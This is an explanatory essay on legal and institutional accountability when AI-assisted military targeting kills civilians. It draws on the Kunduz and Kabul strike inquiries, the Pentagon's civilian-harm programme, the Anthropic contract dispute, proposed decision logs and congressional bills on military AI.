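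Courts would have little basis for judging whether the commander tolerated too much error. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, finds wide disagreement about what error rate would make an autonomous weapon unlawful. She also reports that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or another AI targeting system.

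### The engineer who designed the count

Bo considers it an open question when a programmer could be guilty of a war crime or of contributing to one. The attack may happen years after the programmer's work, with other people's decisions in between. She expects courts to ask what the programmer could foresee, which may be impossible to establish if nobody can explain how the program reached its result.

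The engineer's foresight is easy to establish for the phone count, because its weakness is simple and the engineer had tested for it. But under the Rome Statute, a person who helps with a crime is generally liable only if they act for the purpose of facilitating it, and the engineer's honest report of the test results is evidence against that purpose. An engineer who hid the results so that the army would bomb crowded buildings could meet the purpose requirement.

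Lawyers who review a new weapon before the army uses it might also be held responsible. Bo cites the legal scholar Paola Gaeta's suggestion that a person who seriously neglects that duty could be criminally responsible, if the duty binds individuals as well as the state. Afina (2024), in *Combat Code Compliance*, would apply the law earlier, treating the choice of data and the design of a program as stages at which a state must secure compliance. In the invented case, applying the law at those stages might have led to a rule that switched off the phone count wherever the power was out.

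### The company that sold the program

The ICC can try people but not companies, and civil claims in the United States also face obstacles. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, relatives of some of those killed sued the US government and companies that built the ship's Aegis combat system. An appeals court rejected both claims in 1992. The law protects the government from claims over combat, and the judges extended that protection to its suppliers.

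A supplier can try to prevent harm by restricting how a customer may use its product. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the Pentagon from using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 26 February Anthropic refused to accept such a term. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

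The government argues that the president and the department should control military operations, "not a tech company", in the words of Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. A company cannot see the whole operation, and voters cannot remove its directors. Anthropic has argued that current models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. A developer may know more than its customer about how its product fails, and a use that is lawful in principle can still be dangerous with a particular model.

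Two courts have reached different results under different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, and found its behaviour inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" (quoted in Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, finding that the Pentagon had ample support for seeing a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case, and Morse thinks the court probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

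The dispute is about procurement and free speech, so it will not decide who is legally responsible for an unlawful strike. Anthropic's restriction on weapons probably would not have prevented the strike on the block of flats, because an officer approved it. Contract terms requiring the customer to tell its officers the known failure rates would have been more useful in that case, although the victims' families, unlike the company, probably could not enforce them.

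### The state, and the families' search for a court

Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". A claimant has to show that the conduct was attributable to the state and broke one of its obligations, but does not have to show that any particular officer had a guilty mind.

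That still does not make the state liable for every bad outcome. If the army could reasonably rely on an estimate of three, the attack complied with the proportionality rule, however many people died. But the army's own buyers held the test results, so the state can hardly argue that the warning in them was unavailable to it. Failing to pass the warning on also looks like a breach of the duty to take feasible precautions, which is probably the strongest legal claim in the invented case.

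Families of civilians killed in an attack would struggle to find a court to hear a claim against the state responsible. Only states can bring cases to the International Court of Justice, and only against states that have accepted its jurisdiction. Courts in the families' own country would usually have to refuse the claim, because states are immune from most claims in each other's courts. The International Court of Justice upheld that immunity in 2012 even for claims by Italian victims of Nazi massacres and forced labour. In the United States, the statute that allows claims against the federal government excludes those arising from combat or abroad. The families' own government could take up their claim, but might give it up in a peace settlement.

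### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict what it will do and control it. Matthias argued that this reasoning fails for machines that keep learning, because neither the maker nor the operator can predict their later behaviour. He said society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody could fairly answer for some of what they did.

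Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. In his view, programmers could not fairly be held responsible for choices they neither intended nor could predict, particularly if they had warned the buyer. The officer who sent the weapon into battle would not control which target it chose, and punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought a just war requires somebody to be responsible for the deaths it causes, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

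One reply is that responsibility falls on whoever chose to deploy an unpredictable weapon. A person who releases a bear in a busy street cannot predict whom it will attack, but is to blame for releasing it. This argument is stronger against a minister or general who knew the risk and had alternatives than against a lieutenant whom the army ordered to use the system. It also supports blame for recklessness, not deliberate killing, and the Rome Statute mostly excludes recklessness.

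Others reply that several people can share responsibility. In the invented case, the commander tolerated large errors, the buyers did not pass on a warning, and the officer approved a doubtful figure. All of them may deserve some blame, but none of them had the knowledge the crime requires. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes* (Jain, 2021) describes a responsibility gap both when an algorithm acts and when a human relies on one. The phone count was entirely predictable, though, so the gap here comes from how the army handled information and is easier to close than the one Matthias described.

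The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller objects that war already has such a gap, because a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no war crime. He argues that autonomous weapons make matters worse only if they widen the gap, and that better target recognition might narrow it. Bo answers that nobody has good statistics on human error for the comparison, and that armies should not treat the existing gap as inevitable. Heller's comparison is the right one for deciding whether to adopt a weapon, but it does not help a family whose claim fails, even if the claim would also have failed against a human gunner.

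### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries that people will wrongly blame the nearest human operator when a system he or she barely controlled fails. She calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator absorbs the blame in a way that protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish found that as automation took over more of the flying, people kept treating the pilot as responsible for the flight.

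A 2018 crash in Arizona is a more mixed example, because an operator can be at fault and still take more than a fair share of the blame. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, and that Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

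The approving officer could end up in the same position. Prosecutors could not prove a war crime, but the army could dismiss the officer and announce that it had dealt with the problem. Whether the dismissal would be fair depends on how much time, information and authority the officer had. The officer knew that the power was off but not that the count depended on charged phones. Kwik calls a mistake "forced" if earlier features of the system made it inevitable. The officer's mistake was not quite forced, since he or she could have asked how the program counted, but two minutes left little time to ask.

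### Compensation without fault

The law professor Rebecca Crootof argues that states should pay for what she calls "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which a court can order compensation. In 2016 she proposed making states liable in tort for serious violations of IHL by autonomous weapons, even if nobody had acted intentionally or recklessly. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm from any act of war, lawful or unlawful, with any weapon. The families in the invented case would then have a claim without having to prove what anyone knew.

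A 1972 treaty offers a precedent outside war. It makes a state that launches an object into space liable for the damage the object causes on the ground, regardless of fault. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars. States could accept that rule fairly easily because they expected to pay rarely, but a state planning a bombing campaign would expect to pay often under a similar rule.

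The amount of compensation affects a state's financial incentive to prevent civilian deaths. Suppose a better way of counting residents costs $2 million. At $100,000 per death, an error that killed 31 people would cost the state $3.1 million, so preventing one such error would more than cover the expense. At $5,000 per death, the same error would cost $155,000, and the state would have to prevent 13 of them to recover the $2 million. Low rates could let states, especially rich ones, treat compensation as payment for permission to kill, but high rates might tempt an enemy to keep civilians near its forces because their deaths would cost the attacker money.

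Crootof's proposal is the best answer to the families' lack of a remedy, because it doesn't require proof of a guilty mind in a chain of people who each knew too little. Criminal law would still be needed for officers who knowingly kill too many people. A tribunal would also still have to decide whose bomb hit the building and which of the dead were civilians, and the attacking state may hold most of the evidence.

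## What followed past strike errors

Automation can remove only the accountability that already exists. Two American inquiries into strikes that people planned and approved suggest how much that is. The US military disciplined 16 people after a 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, and nobody after a 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

### The hospital in Kunduz

Early on 3 October 2015, during fighting between Afghan forces and the Taliban, a US AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in northern Afghanistan that belonged to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The attack killed 14 staff members, 24 patients and four caretakers, according to Stars and Stripes (2016). The Hill reports that the intended target was an insurgent-controlled site about 400 metres away.

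General John Campbell, then the commander of US forces in Afghanistan, described the chain of errors that November:

1. The crew took off early to help troops in danger, without the usual briefing or the no-strike data that would have identified the hospital.
2. Equipment on the aircraft failed, so the crew could not send video or exchange electronic messages.
3. The crew believed someone had fired a missile at them and moved about eight miles away, which made their targeting systems less accurate. The target's coordinates now led them to an open field.
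4. They looked for a nearby building that matched the Afghan soldiers' description of the target, and settled on the hospital.
5. When the aircraft came closer, the coordinates led to the right building, but the crew stayed with the hospital.
6. A minute before firing, the crew gave the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had the no-strike list but did not notice the match.
7. MSF telephoned about 12 minutes into the attack. By the time headquarters understood the mistake, the gunship had stopped firing, after nearly half an hour.

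Comparing coordinates with a list is easy for a computer, so even simple software connected to the no-strike list could have raised an alarm at step 6, before the first shot.

In April 2016 the military announced that it had disciplined 16 people, including a general. Six received counselling, seven received letters of reprimand, two had to retrain and one lost a command, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016). Commanders also ordered five of the 16 out of Afghanistan. A letter of reprimand can prevent future promotions (Mother Jones, 2016), but nobody faced a criminal charge.

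The investigators found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, according to DW's *US military* (2016). They did not call the attack a war crime, because the people involved had not known the building was a hospital. MSF called it one and demanded an independent investigation (BuzzFeed News' *No Criminal Charges For U.S. Military Members In Deadly Afghanistan Hospital Bombing*), but the Pentagon refused. Human Rights Watch objected in *Afghan Inquiry Slaps Wrists, Sidelines Justice* (2016) that the military had "investigated itself and decided no crimes had been committed".

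### The family in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, US forces were looking for a second attacker. A strike team in Qatar mistook Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, for a threat and followed his car through the city (Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*). The team had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul. When Ahmadi loaded water containers into his, the team thought he was loading explosives.

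The missile killed Ahmadi and nine other people at his home. Seven of the dead were children, the youngest of them two years old, according to CIVIC, an American group that works to protect civilians in war. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at first called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake about three weeks later, after New York Times reporters had traced Ahmadi's movements on the day of the strike.

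Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that the video contained evidence of children at the site two minutes before launch, which the team had missed. Said blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes). He found no violation of law and no criminal negligence by any individual. He found "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved", as quoted in Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021).

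Said left any decision about discipline to commanders. The generals in charge of Central Command and Special Operations Command recommended no discipline, and in December the defense secretary approved their proposals for improving strike procedures, according to *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (Baldor, 2021).

### What the investigators could reconstruct

Both inquiries had good records to work from, but the public received much more of one than of the other.

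| | Kunduz | Kabul |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Three generals from outside the command in Afghanistan | The Air Force's inspector general |
| Evidence | Over 65 interviews, a visit to the site, recordings of the crew | 29 interviews, the strike team's intelligence, video and communications |
| What they could establish | Where each error occurred, almost minute by minute | How the team misread what it saw |
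| What the military published | A redacted report | A fact sheet |

Central Command posted the Kunduz report in its online reading room (CENTCOM). Said's report is classified to protect sources and methods, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). New York Times journalists later obtained the strike video and, through a lawsuit, 66 redacted pages from an earlier military investigation. According to those pages, analysts suspected civilian deaths within minutes of the strike, long before the Pentagon acknowledged any.

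The investigators explained the Kabul strike in detail, yet nobody was punished. Punishing nobody is defensible if each person made only a small, understandable mistake. But the same reasoning could excuse almost any error that a large enough team makes together, which was already a problem for all-human teams.

### The civilian harm programme

Reporting on strikes like the one in Kabul helped push the Pentagon to reform. Congress had already required a policy on civilian casualties in 2018. In August 2022 the Pentagon published its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Defense Department's internal watchdog, describes what happened next.

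The department issued an instruction in December 2023 that assigned responsibilities and set procedures for preventing, assessing and responding to civilian harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued their own in July 2024 and revised the main targeting manual that September. The Army set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and began building a database to record incidents in a standard form. The plan also called for "red teams" to challenge the assumptions behind planned strikes. Such a team might have questioned the assumptions about the water containers in Kabul. By the end of 2024 the Pentagon had hired more than 160 people for this work, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report*.

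The programme already had problems before it was cut. Fourteen parts of the department struggled to hire qualified staff, and the steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024. Even so, by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four.

That month, two senior officials proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the centre, and in May the department asked Congress to repeal the law that requires it. Congress has not done so. The defense secretary announced no decision, but offices stopped work anyway. The steering committee stopped meeting, and the Army stopped funding the database, which was due to open on 1 October 2025. Staffing across the programme fell to about a tenth of what it had been. Central Command's team went from about ten people to one while the command was carrying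 out thousands of strikes in Iran.

The effect on accountability showed in May 2026, when senators asked Admiral Cooper of Central Command about public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. Cooper said his command had not looked into them. Five days later he told a House committee that he had spent the weekend assessing them with his team, and that only the Minab school matched a US strike. Investigating a single strike in Kabul required 29 interviews, so a few days is very little time to assess that many sites.

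Some officers think the programme is unsuited to a major war. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that a targeting system built for fighting insurgents is unlikely to be useful against an enemy such as China. But when the Pentagon polled commanders about three ways of cutting the programme, they all rejected the cuts, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026). By late August the Pentagon was considering a partial restoration. In September the United States had no delegation at a NATO headquarters meeting of a civilian-protection group it had co-founded (Allam and Rose (2026), *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

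### An old failure at a new speed

These cases support the argument that weak accountability comes from institutions rather than AI. People misidentified the hospital and the aid worker, commanders chose the penalties, and officials cut the staff who investigate civilian deaths. Hina Shamsi of the American Civil Liberties Union told a Senate committee in 2022 that the United States had failed in its duties to protect civilians even in wars that Congress had authorised. On this view, banning targeting software would not fix the main problem, and an army that investigated errors properly could use it safely.

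Those who worry about AI reply that it makes the old problem worse. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites Airwars' count of 17,000 targets struck by the United States and Israel in 40 days in Iran, and a Pentagon official's sworn statement that a version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to work on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. If one in 200 of the 17,000 targets needed an inquiry like the one in Kabul, investigators would have to complete 85 inquiries and interview nearly 2,500 people. No evidence establishes how much AI contributed to the pace of the strikes, but more strikes require more inquiries whatever the cause.

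Software also divides the work further. In Kunduz, investigators could ask the crew why they had stayed with the wrong building. If one program had ranked the target, another had summarised the intelligence and a company had since replaced both, no witness could explain those steps. The institutional argument better explains why so few people have been punished, but the reply is right that automation could take away investigators' ability to find out what happened.

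### What a decision log could record

Software could also help investigators through the logs that supporters of automation propose. A useful one would contain at least the following.

| Entry | What an investigator could check |
|---|---|
| The data used, with dates | Whether an old or wrong record caused the error |
| The model's version and settings | Which other strikes relied on the same version |
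| The estimate and any warnings, as displayed | What the officer knew |
| Time spent and files opened | Whether the officer had a real chance to notice the error |
| The approver and their reasons | Who decided, and what they thought the target was worth |

If investigators discovered that one version of a program undercounted residents, the second entry would let them list every strike that had relied on that version and recheck them all. Nobody can do the same for strikes that relied on a human analyst who habitually misreads rooftops.

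The log would have to store the program's actual output, because running a language model again on the same file may produce a different answer, and an update may have replaced the version the officer used. The army also needs the right to examine the program itself. The Brennan Center, an American legal institute, points out that commercial software is opaque, which makes it hard for the military to check its own targeting tools for hidden biases.

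Some entries are easy to fake. If an army penalised officers for reviews shorter than five minutes, they could leave each file open for five minutes without reading it. Officers in a hurry may also paste the same reasons into every form.

A log that covered only the last step could also make blame less fair. It would record, for example, that a lieutenant approved a target in 40 seconds, but not that a general had demanded 200 targets by the evening. The army would therefore need to log the orders, quotas and casualty limits too, with the names of the people responsible for them.

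### Who may read the log

A log is of little use to victims if the command that carried out the strike decides who sees it. In Kabul, the military had its own video and its analysts had early suspicions, but reporters forced the correction. The Minab report has stayed inside the Pentagon, and the Dutch defence ministry lost track of its Hawija footage for years.

An independent reader would need to be outside the chain of command that ordered the strike and have clearance to see secret intelligence. They would also need the power to publish at least a summary and to choose which strikes to examine, since a command that selects the files can leave out the worst ones. Engineers can make tampering visible by storing with each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry, so that the codes no longer match if someone alters or deletes one. The system would also need a second copy stored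 elsewhere, because otherwise someone could change an entry and recalculate all the codes that follow.

Inspectors general meet some of these conditions. The DoD Inspector General announced an evaluation of Southern Command's targeting process in May 2026. But inspectors general can only recommend changes. When the DoD Inspector General advised the Pentagon to plan how it would comply with the law on civilian harm, the under secretary for policy disagreed that it needed a plan. President Trump also dismissed the previous inspector general in January 2025, and finding a successor took nearly a year. The Intercept (2026) reported that a former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's own centre called the 2026 report a "whitewash".

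Officers may also be less candid if they expect outsiders to read their reasons. The US Air Force deals with a similar problem after crashes by running two separate investigations, a safety investigation in which it can promise witnesses confidentiality and another whose findings it publishes. Strike inquiries could copy this arrangement, although families would never see some of the most revealing testimony.

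### Bills before Congress

Several U.S. senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* deals most directly with records. It covers software that recommends targets as well as autonomous weapons. Before the military could use such a system in operations, a very senior official would have to confirm in writing that it kept logs "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review". Congress would normally receive 15 days' notice identifying the accountable decision-makers and operators.

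This would close a gap by ensuring that commanders have the data they need after a disaster. But the notice covers a category of software, so the people it identifies may not be those who approve a particular strike. Senator Adam Schiff's bill is more specific and would require an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions and maintain an office for civilian harm.

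Parts of these proposals entered the annual defence bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), but the two chambers still had to agree on one text. The House version would extend Directive 3000.09 to software that helps select targets. One analyst told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change" (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). The Senate version would set up a repository of failures in autonomous weapons and military AI.

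A repository of software failures could miss the most important cases, because an outdated database entry like the one behind the Minab strike may not count as a malfunction. Just Security finds that few of the bills require anyone to report civilian harm itself, and that none provides for investigating strikes in which AI contributed to such harm. Adding "any strike that killed civilians" to the list of reportable incidents would help more than adding more technical faults.

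### A minimum time and a mandatory pause

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends that the law set a minimum decision time before an autonomous system may use lethal force. This would rule out approving a strike in a few seconds, though a defence against incoming rockets would need an exemption. A minimum time would not have saved the family in Kabul, because the strike team watched Ahmadi's car for about eight hours and grew more confident in its mistake.

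Brian Hudson makes a more ambitious proposal in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Software companies often stop releasing new features once a service has failed too many times, and Hudson wants a similar rule in war. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would lead to a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation of the system's role.

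Whether this worked would depend on the details. Suppose one strike in 1,000 caused grave harm. At 460 strikes a day, that would happen about every two days, and a one-week suspension each time would keep the system off almost permanently. Hudson could fairly answer that an army with that record ought to stop, but suspending the software would not necessarily suspend the strikes, and officers working without it might make more mistakes. The rule would also give commanders a new reason to deny civilian deaths, so somebody outside the command would have to decide when the evidence was credible.

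A narrower pause seems more practical. After Minab, for example, Central Command could have paused only its strikes on fixed buildings with unchecked entries. That would have suspended use of the suspect data by both people and programs.

### Questions from Congress

Lawmakers can ask what happened without passing a new statute. In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) set out in November what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and protections against civilian harm. After Kunduz, Kabul and Minab, the most useful questions would be narrow ones with checkable answers, such as which version of the software ranked a given target, how long the approving officer had the file open, and who outside Central Command has read the log.

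An official can still answer vaguely, as Cooper's two accounts in one week suggest, so Congress needs a way to apply pressure. According to The Contrarian, Kori Schake of the American Enterprise Institute advises Congress to refuse the Pentagon's funding requests and nominations until it gets satisfactory answers. Tess Bridgeman of Just Security suggests commissions of inquiry and, where criminal charges would be difficult, penalties such as removal from command.

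Congress has found it harder to make the Pentagon act than to stop it from acting. It kept the civilian-protection centre in law and provided $11.6 million for this work in the 2026 budget. The Pentagon had once estimated that it would need $72.8 million a year. Just Security could not establish whether the Pentagon had spent the money on protecting civilians.
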